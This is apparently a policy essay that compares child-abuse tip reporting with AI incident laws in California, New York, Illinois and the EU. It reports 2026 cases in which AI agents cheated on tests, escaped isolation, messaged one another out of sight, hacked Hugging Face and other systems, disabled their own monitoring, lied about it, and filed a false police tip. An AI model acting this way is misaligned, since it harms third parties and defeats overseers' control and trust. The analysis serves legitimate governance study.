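Some American investigators say they receive too many bad tips. One called many of Meta's tips "just kind of junk" in a *Guardian* story that appears in Briefly's *Meta's AI sending 'junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say*. The investigator's unit received thousands of tips from Meta each month. Some described nothing criminal, while others suggested a crime but lacked the images or messages needed to prove it. Reports from Instagram had risen especially fast.

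NCMEC made similar criticisms in a letter to Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. He published them in April and opened an inquiry into eight companies that had sent 81% of the reports in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Meta's most serious problem was with nearly 1.2 million reports about enticement and trafficking, many of which the police couldn't pursue. Those were about four-fifths of all reports in the two categories that Congress had added in 2024, so the new duty produced many reports without ensuring their quality.

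Meta (2026) replied in May that it had already fixed much of this, and that some of the fault lay with NCMEC. Its account of three problems shows how a report can fail after a company has found something real:

- Meta's software estimates users' ages and sometimes decides that a self-declared adult is really a child. The reports didn't explain how, so officers couldn't persuade a judge to authorise a request for records. Meta rewrote the explanation in March 2025 and began to include at least 30 messages of conversation in text-based reports.
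- A fault in the way Meta grouped files together led it to send violent images that had nothing to do with children. NCMEC complained in October 2025, and Meta released its first fix in December.
- In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC agreed on a separate category for less serious sexual messages, which were not supposed to go straight to the task forces. NCMEC's system sent them there anyway because of a coding error. Meta discovered the error in January 2026, and says that correcting it cut the number of reports without CSAM reaching the task forces by about 45%.

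The 45% figure comes from Meta, which has an interest in sharing the blame. But if the figure is roughly right, one software error at the receiving agency had almost doubled the number of such reports that police had to read. A legislator who saw only the complaints would have tried to change the companies' behaviour and missed the software error.

The other companies had different problems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) lists what each had changed by August.

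| Company | Reports in 2025 | NCMEC's complaint | Change by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly 11 million | Weak enticement reports, duplicates, irrelevant violent images | More notes for police, stricter check that the conduct is reportable |
| TikTok | 3.6 million | Routine reports of content unrelated to child exploitation | Far fewer irrelevant reports |
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | No location or suspect in any report | Employees check matches, and reports include files and web addresses |
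| Snapchat | 752,000 | Too little substance in reports about chats | More chat history, evidence that the offender knew the child's age |
| Discord | 490,000 | Chats without the user's location or account | Account and location details |
| xAI | 135,000 | Over 90% originally unusable | Old reports resubmitted with user details |
| Grindr | 111,000 | Location in only 4% of reports | About 7,000 reports resubmitted, 54,000 more promised |
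| Roblox | 65,000 | Victims not identified, too few reports of sadistic groups | Clearer identification of victims |

Over-reporting and under-reporting again occurred together. Roblox sent few reports about groups that coerce children into hurting themselves, although the public was reporting such groups on its platform. Meta sent millions of reports but, by NCMEC's count, failed 11 times to flag a child talking about suicide. Meta answered that NCMEC had asked it to limit those alerts to the most urgent cases, a request an overloaded agency would make.

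Snapchat's record suggests that NCMEC has a looser standard for actionable reports than police do. Police judged more than 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on to be not actionable. The share among all Snapchat reports could be much lower, because officers may be more likely to comment on bad reports than good ones.

In August NCMEC wrote to Grassley that all eight companies had "significantly" improved their reporting. Grassley credited the inquiry, but some of the improvements predate it. xAI resubmitted its old reports in 2025, after NCMEC complained to X Corp. Meta began sending the last known location of Instagram users in April 2025, a year before the inquiry, though the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* lists this among the improvements Meta was making in response to NCMEC. NCMEC had also noticed better reports from Amazon, Grindr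 and xAI in the first months of 2026.

The inquiry probably sped up improvements to the reports. Grindr had given "passive responses" to NCMEC for some time, and the share of its reports with a location had fallen from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025. TikTok had told NCMEC that it couldn't say when it would fix its irrelevant reports, but it promised a senator several improvements within 60 days. Congress hadn't changed what a report must contain, and the statute doesn't penalize bad reports, so these companies were responding to public embarrassment or the fear of a stricter law. Whether the effect will last is unclear, and NCMEC has not yet published figures showing how much the reports have improved.

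### Children found through reports

The CyberTipline leads police to abused children. In February 2026 it received a report with images of a man abusing an infant boy. NCMEC's analysts saw that the images were new, and data embedded in the files pointed to a possible address in Louisiana. Within five hours of receiving this information, state investigators had identified the child and arrested the offender, according to Shehan.

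Other cases depend on small clues. In September 2025 analysts noticed a logo on a boy's sports uniform, traced it to a middle school in Oklahoma and found a possible name. Local police identified the boy and made him safe within hours. That year NCMEC began tracking more than 11,000 new cases of exploitation and sent more than 9,400 of them to law enforcement to help identify the victims.

NCMEC's largest figure is harder to credit to companies' reports. Police have identified more than 36,000 children in abuse images with the help of a programme that began in 2002, but that programme also relies on images that officers seize from offenders, which may be unrelated to any CyberTip. More than 275 of the children NCMEC knows about were victims of AI-generated images, and the offender often had direct access to the child. An "AI" report can therefore concern a real child in danger, which is one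 reason NCMEC can't ignore that category.

Neither Shehan's testimony nor NCMEC's annual report gives the share of reports that lead to an arrest or a rescue. One can calculate precision for Amazon's reports, because Amazon checked them, but not for the other 20 million. The successes show that some reports are extremely valuable, even if few lead to an arrest or a rescue. But the successes can't show whether twice as many reports would help investigators find more children or only delay the search for those in danger.

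The Louisiana case moved quickly because the company had sent the images with their embedded data intact, although the law would have allowed it to leave them out.

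## What AI incident laws require

AI incident laws mostly require developers to report on themselves, whereas the CyberTipline collects reports about users. Such laws are still rare. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. In the United States, state laws impose these duties. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027.

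### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about four kinds of critical safety incident involving their frontier models. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

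| Kind of incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering: unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of the model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception: the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the event must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

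To count as catastrophic, harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

These definitions leave out some alarming events. Stealing the weights of the world's most capable model, for example, is not a critical safety incident until somebody gets hurt. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers responded to opponents by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, warned that this high threshold reduces the burden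 on companies but might deprive governments of information they need to prevent later harm.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" slightly more broadly, to include weight theft that causes only property damage. But that definition determines which employees are protected, so it doesn't make any more incidents reportable.

Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before it has caused any harm. The law exempts deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so researchers who provoke a model into lying don't have to report the lies. But if a model unexpectedly hid its actions during a test of its programming skills, the developer might still have to report it.

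It is harder to tell when deception shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk." SB 53 sets no probability threshold and lists no warning signs. Pennsylvania's pediatricians disagreed widely about what "reasonable suspicion" meant, and AI developers could easily disagree as much about SB 53's phrase. Unlike the pediatricians, developers would be judging their own product, which gives them a reason to read the phrase narrowly.

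### What happens after an incident in California

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to the four kinds of critical safety incident, most of which require an injury. It will therefore mainly cover cases in which somebody has been hurt and others are still in danger. A developer that noticed a model about to cause its first injury might have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

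The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Later additions are optional. A company could comply with a paragraph, much as a technology company can send the CyberTipline a report with no suspect or location. Reports with little detail should do less damage for AI incidents, because an office that receives five a year can call every developer. SB 53 requires the office to review each report but doesn't itself give the office power to demand more information.

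The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering any risk to trade secrets and security. The public will learn about them mainly through an anonymized, aggregated yearly summary. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its list of agency reports.

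Under SB 53, large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under SB 53 for failing to report.

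### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original defined a safety incident much more broadly. In the text that the New York State Senate published, an incident had to give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm, and one kind was a model acting on its own without a user's request. The amended act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), replaces this definition with California's four kinds of incident in almost identical words. It also lowers the maximum fines, which were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

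Illinois requires reports of the same four kinds of incident. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The three states' laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in who receives the reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
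| Receiver | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| First yearly summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

All three have the 24-hour rule, keep reports out of public records and fine only large developers.

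New York's "reasonable belief" standard may matter more than its shorter deadline. In California, a developer could investigate for weeks before deciding that it had discovered an incident, and the 15 days would begin only then. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This resembles the "reasonable suspicion" standard in child abuse law, but it lowers only the certainty a developer needs, because the suspected event must still be one of the same four events.

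New York and Illinois both make large developers pay for running the reporting system, so the agencies that will receive the reports should be better prepared than Pennsylvania's were when the state widened its child abuse reporting duty. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, including requirements to provide information after an incident. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, however, every report goes straight to the attorney general, the same official who can sue the developer.

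### The European Union's broader definition

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

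A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four harms, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare with the American definitions:

- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
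- serious harm to property or the environment

In the EU, a single death is enough to require a report, even if no one lost control of the model. But the EU's definition excludes near misses and has no equivalent of California's deception category, so a developer whose model secretly disabled its monitoring may have nothing to report if no harm followed.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets the reporting deadlines that Article 55 lacks. Companies that sign it have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Office should learn much more from these follow-up reports than California would from the single paragraph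 that could satisfy its law.

Article 73 sets similar deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days, but it applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. For now, the relevant duty for frontier developers is in Article 55.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, 3% is $30 million, which is more than the $25.1 million fine at which the penalty alone would have made the developer in the earlier example report. The law's weakness is its definition of a serious incident. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the reporting duty depends on that definition, and uncertainty about its scope may partly explain why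 some incidents have gone unreported. The institute wants the AI Office to interpret the definition in light of the law's purpose. That would bring in more reports, though a clearer text would give companies less room to argue.

### Could federal law replace the state duties?

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws since December 2025, when it issued an executive order threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funding. In March 2026, after two legislative attempts had failed, the White House released a framework for a federal standard that would override state rules (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). In August, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) still described the future of the state laws as unclear.

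A federal law wouldn't necessarily weaken the reporting duties. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint OpenAI published in June that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. California and New York may let a developer comply by following federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as their own, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois has a similar provision but also requires the federal rules to include independent audits.

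The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further and override the incident reporting rules of all three states. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that nothing in the bill makes the override depend on the new federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, the override could survive and leave developers with no American reporting duty.

The state laws have changed little since their passage. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), checked in late October, shows no change to that part of the RAISE Act since April. A New York State Senate bill, *S. 10373* (2026), would add yearly checks by outside verifiers but would not change what counts as an incident.

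### One break-in under each law

Suppose an AI agent working on a programming task breaks into another company's server. It reads a few files and leaves, and the repairs cost $5,000. Would the developer have to report it?

The developer probably wouldn't have to report this incident in California, New York or Illinois. Nobody touched the model's weights, nobody was injured, and the damage was $5,000, far below the $1 billion threshold. The only remaining ground for reporting is deception, which counts only if the agent deceived its own developer, not just the server's owner. If the agent also deleted log entries that its developer uses to monitor it, the developer would have to decide whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that the risk hadn't increased because it already knew the model sometimes did such things. Under that reading, a developer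 would have less to report about a model that misbehaved more often.

New York's original trigger would have made a report much more likely. The agent broke in without a user asking it to, which is decent evidence that the same model could do something worse.

Whether the EU would require a report may depend on what was in the files. If they contained personal data, the break-in might breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right in the EU. If they contained only source code, there would be no obvious harm of the required kind. The Code of Practice sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which suggests that it was meant to cover some intrusions, but a $5,000 one may not be serious enough.

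AI incident laws mostly require a report only after serious harm has occurred, whereas child abuse laws also require reports of minor warning signs. A teacher must report a suspicious bruise, however minor, because it may be the only visible sign of something much worse.

### How the duties compare with child abuse reporting

| Part of the duty | Child abuse laws | State AI incident laws |
|---|---|---|
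| Trigger | Reasonable suspicion | Harm that has happened, or dangerous deception |
| Reporters | Millions of individuals | A handful of companies |
| Accused | Usually somebody else | The reporter's own model |
| Penalty for silence | Fine or jail for the individual | Fine for the company |
| Protection for reporters | Confidentiality and immunity | Confidentiality |

American schools alone employ more than three million teachers. By contrast, Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in October 2025 that only a few models were thought to exceed SB 53's computing threshold, though they expected other major developers to cross it soon. With so few reporters, an agency can learn what each company's reports usually contain and ask about anything unclear. But if one company reads the law narrowly, the agency may lose much of its information, whereas one overcautious teacher hardly affects a state hotline.

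None of the three state laws requires an individual employee to report an AI incident, and an executive who decides not to report one faces no personal penalty under them, unlike a teacher who stays silent about abuse. SB 53 does prohibit retaliation against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and disclose a violation or a catastrophic danger. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed.

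The lack of immunity may matter most. None of the three state laws protects a developer from the consequences of what it reports. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, so an honest incident report could show that a company had violated its framework, and the attorney general could then seek a fine. The developer may therefore have to give evidence against itself, which teachers rarely have to do under child abuse reporting laws.

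Ordinary teachers and doctors are a poor guide to how AI developers will behave. The scandals at Penn State and Children's Hospital Colorado are closer precedents, because each institution's own reputation was at stake.

### How many reports will the laws produce?

As worded, the state laws should produce very few reports. Deaths and billion-dollar losses should be rare, and companies could hardly hide the worst of them. Most reports that tell the authorities something new would have to come under the deception category, where each developer judges for itself whether the risk has materially increased.

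Confidentiality may help. The earlier example of a developer hiding an incident assumed that filing would make the news public and cost the company $5 million. Let $R$ be that loss and $\ell$ the chance that a confidential report leaks. As before, $q$ is the chance that the incident comes out anyway, $F$ the fine and $c$ the cost of filing. A company that is certain the incident is reportable then saves money by filing when

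$$qF > c + \ell(1-q)R$$

The last term includes $1-q$ because a leaked report does extra damage only if the incident would otherwise have stayed secret. With the earlier figures, in which $q$ is 20% and filing costs $20,000, California's $1 million fine makes filing worthwhile if the chance of a leak is below 4.5%. From January 2027, failing to report the same incident could bring a first fine of $1 million in each of three states. The company would then file if the chance of a leak was below 14.5%, although sending the report to more agencies also makes a leak more likely.

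Doubt about the definition removes most of this incentive. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model's deception legally counts, the expected fines in the three states fall from $600,000 to $60,000, and the chance of a leak has to be below 1%. These numbers are illustrative, and courts may impose much less than the maximum. They suggest that the fines will work better for clear disasters than for ambiguous early warnings, which are the incidents a regulator is least likely to learn about from other sources.

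Companies could still report more than the law requires, since they may want a good relationship with their regulator. With so few companies involved, some extra reports would do little harm. California and Illinois also encourage reports about models below the computing threshold. But a surge in reports like the one that followed Pennsylvania's reforms is very unlikely, because the state AI laws lack its two causes, a low threshold of suspicion and a large number of reporters.

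Child abuse research also offers little help in measuring whether these laws work. Western Australia had hundreds of reports a year to compare before and after its mandate, while California's yearly summary may cover a handful of incidents or none. If a large school district reported no abuse for a year, officials would know something was wrong, because surveys show roughly how common abuse is. Nobody has comparable figures for dangerous deception by AI models, so a summary listing no incidents could mean that none occurred or that no developer reported one.

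## The first year of AI incident reporting

The first official count of critical safety incidents under California's SB 53 is due on January 1, 2027, but companies, researchers and state officials disclosed enough in 2026 for an early test of the law. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of several organisations. California concluded that the best-known break-in, at the company Hugging Face, fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

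### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its unreleased models can hack, partly to decide what safeguards they need. In July 2026, during one of these tests, its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat by finding the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release did most of the damage.

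OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they left messages for one another, reached the internet and began to divide up the work. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

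| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices |
| July 4–8 | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI repairs the system and resumes testing |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
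| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did, though it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch on July 16, apparently to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

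In late May, about seven weeks before the alert, a team at OpenAI noticed the agents' messages and internet use, which were part of the problem. A different team handled the July outage, and the leaders of that response didn't know how significant the messages were. SB 53 places the duty to report on the company, not on each employee, so a warning that one team never passes on may not start the 15-day reporting period.

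### Why SB 53 didn't apply

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is roughly what one would expect from the law's wording, since nobody is known to have been killed or injured and the theft of four code repositories falls far short of $1 billion in property damage. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to veto his broader bill, SB 1047, and sign this one.

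That left deception, which doesn't require harm. OpenAI said the agents got around controls meant to isolate them, and called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. Yet the state evidently didn't think this was enough to count as deception. Other developers can now cite the state's conclusion when they decide whether their own models' behaviour is reportable.

A later case comes closer to the law's definition. In October OpenAI described two incidents in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. That looks like a model deceiving its developer about monitoring, so the only remaining question under SB 53 is whether it showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign"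 over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. A developer that doesn't know why its model made a false denial can't be very confident that the risk hasn't increased, but the law doesn't clearly require it to file a report.

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also wanted stronger security requirements throughout a model's development.

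OpenAI's proposal may have been partly self-interested. Darren Kimura, a chief executive, told Fortune that OpenAI can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than smaller competitors can (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But self-interest isn't a reason to reject the proposal if the rules are worth having.

A better objection is that OpenAI's definition of a serious incident closely fits the scandal that had just happened. It covers conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would count, but an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring would not, because no third party was involved. Pennsylvania also responded to a scandal when it rewrote its child abuse law after the Sandusky case, but it erred in the opposite direction by making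 the duty to report very broad.

### What the companies published by choice

OpenAI and Anthropic told the public far more than SB 53 would have required them to tell the state. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of it the same day.

OpenAI still controlled what the outside researchers examined. It asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates include the attack but exclude the warnings in May and the slow discovery in July, which are more useful for judging whether OpenAI was careless. OpenAI's own account covers both, so the company didn't conceal them, but the public has to rely on its explanation.

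The attack also led other companies to look for similar problems. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic published its findings on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

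Anthropic took longer to find a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system in January. The company's first review missed the batch of records that contained it. Staff found the batch in August while preparing material for METR's outside investigation, according to SecurityWeek.

In September OpenAI began publishing shorter reports of misbehaving agents. It released six on September 16 and promised to keep publishing them regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). By October 16 it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

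Anthropic followed on October 9 with *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations. That is a substantial precaution, and it suggests that the company took minor incidents seriously as warnings.

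### Months between the event and the notice

| Incident | When it happened | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on July 19 and publishes on July 21 | 8 days to detection, 10 to publication |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal | June | The Australian government learns of it in September | About 3 months to notice |
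| Claude submits a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic finds it, tells the police and publishes on October 9 | About 2 months to notice, 3 to publication |
| Anthropic model breaks into another organisation's system | January | Anthropic finds it in August | About 7 months to detection |

The Hugging Face case moved fastest, probably because the victim had already noticed the attack and announced it. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that it may have taken several days for anybody to stop the agents once they were operating online.

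The Medicare breach shows how a small incident can become a serious one for the people affected. Australia's prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government could not check the portal for damage for roughly three months because it didn't know about the breach. In early September, OpenAI said it was still notifying organisations its models had affected in less significant ways, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

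In Philadelphia, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders through a police website. The police marked it as spam, so it probably wasted little of their time, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A more convincing tip could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person for those two months.

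A shorter legal deadline would have done little about most of these delays. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, and OpenAI published within two days of its security alert. Anthropic found the January break-in in August, so even a report filed within 15 days would have come seven months after the break-in. The Medicare case may be an exception, depending on when OpenAI discovered the breach.

### The wiki that outsiders found

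Outside researchers exposed at least one episode that OpenAI had left out of its disclosures. On September 4 a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. People had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

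OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. It said it had considered the posts similar to other misbehaviour it had already described, and that AI developers "do not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such things. According to CTech, OpenAI didn't immediately explain why it had waited for the outside report.

Its explanation is plausible. Posting on a nearly abandoned wiki does much less harm than breaking into a company, and without a standard, somebody has to decide which incidents deserve a separate report. But the 17,000 posts on somebody else's website were also an early sign that agents were communicating where nobody was watching, and such communication became a large part of the Hugging Face attack. Child abuse laws require teachers to report minor bruises largely because they, too, can be early signs of something worse.

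Anyone could check the wiki's public record. Outsiders have no such record of what agents do inside a developer's own systems, so the discovery is little help in estimating how many internal incidents remain unpublished.

The only available figure comes from the California attorney general's lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, fewer than a quarter of that number if the two counts are comparable. They may not be, since a "loss of control" could include a brief escape that harmed nobody, and some of the 19 may not have happened during testing.

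### Narrow trigger, poor detection or fear?

SB 53's narrow reporting trigger best explains why the law didn't produce a report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had already disclosed the attack publicly, so embarrassment can't explain the missing report. The same argument applies to the other incidents that companies published, although a company might publish a mild account and still want to avoid a formal report that officials could use against it.

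Saying that few qualifying events occurred is nearly the same explanation, because the trigger decides which events qualify. Many events in 2026 would have qualified under the broader standard in New York's original RAISE Act, which included a model acting on its own without a user's request.

The EU's definition might cover cases that California's doesn't. OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and violent crimes. If a European user died in similar circumstances, that single death might be a serious incident under the AI Act, though OpenAI could dispute that its model caused it.

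Undetected incidents would have been a serious problem even under a broader law. Anthropic found none of its four break-ins until another company's scandal prompted it to look. Such incidents were also rare. The first review found three in about 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000, and the company eventually scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Software that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of those transcripts would have raised 481,000 false alarms. Companies face the same base-rate problem when they look for dangerous users, but a false alarm about an incident takes up staff time rather than sending police to someone's home.

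Fear of liability is harder to test because researchers can't study incidents that companies successfully hide. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack five days after the victim announced it, and acknowledged the wiki posts a day after researchers described them. This timing fits a company that discloses when it expects to be found out. But OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until the day before it accepted responsibility, so poor detection better explains that case. Also, no outsider seems to have accused Anthropic over its January break-in or OpenAI over most of its 19 cases.

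Publicity probably did more than the law to get these incidents disclosed. Publicity also seems to have raised reports of physical abuse in Western Australia in 2009, but most of that increase later disappeared. Voluntary AI disclosures could decline in the same way once journalists and legislators lose interest, and the reports required by SB 53 as written would replace very few of them.

### Will the lawsuit discourage candour?

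California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack and subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. A separate coalition of 15 states has demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

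The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He is also seeking $2,500 for each violation. If each of the 80 alleged losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would total only about $200,000, a fifth of SB 53's maximum fine for a single failure to report. A court could count violations differently, but OpenAI is probably most worried about the court order and the loss of profits.

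The state mainly argues that OpenAI was careless. In *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Huo (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and ignored signs that they had escaped, while assuring the public that it had strong protections. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments".

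OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published detailed reports, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general.

Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures support OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread, but they don't show that OpenAI took enough care. Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a mistaken connection, whereas an OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission weeks before the attack. But that observation may have seemed less alarming in May than it does now, and OpenAI did make repairs in early July. The court will have to decide whether OpenAI's response was reasonable.

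The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. According to the lawsuit, the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, publishing some incidents helped OpenAI appear open while it withheld others. But the state also says OpenAI officials disclosed the 80 losses of control, more than any company has reported publicly.

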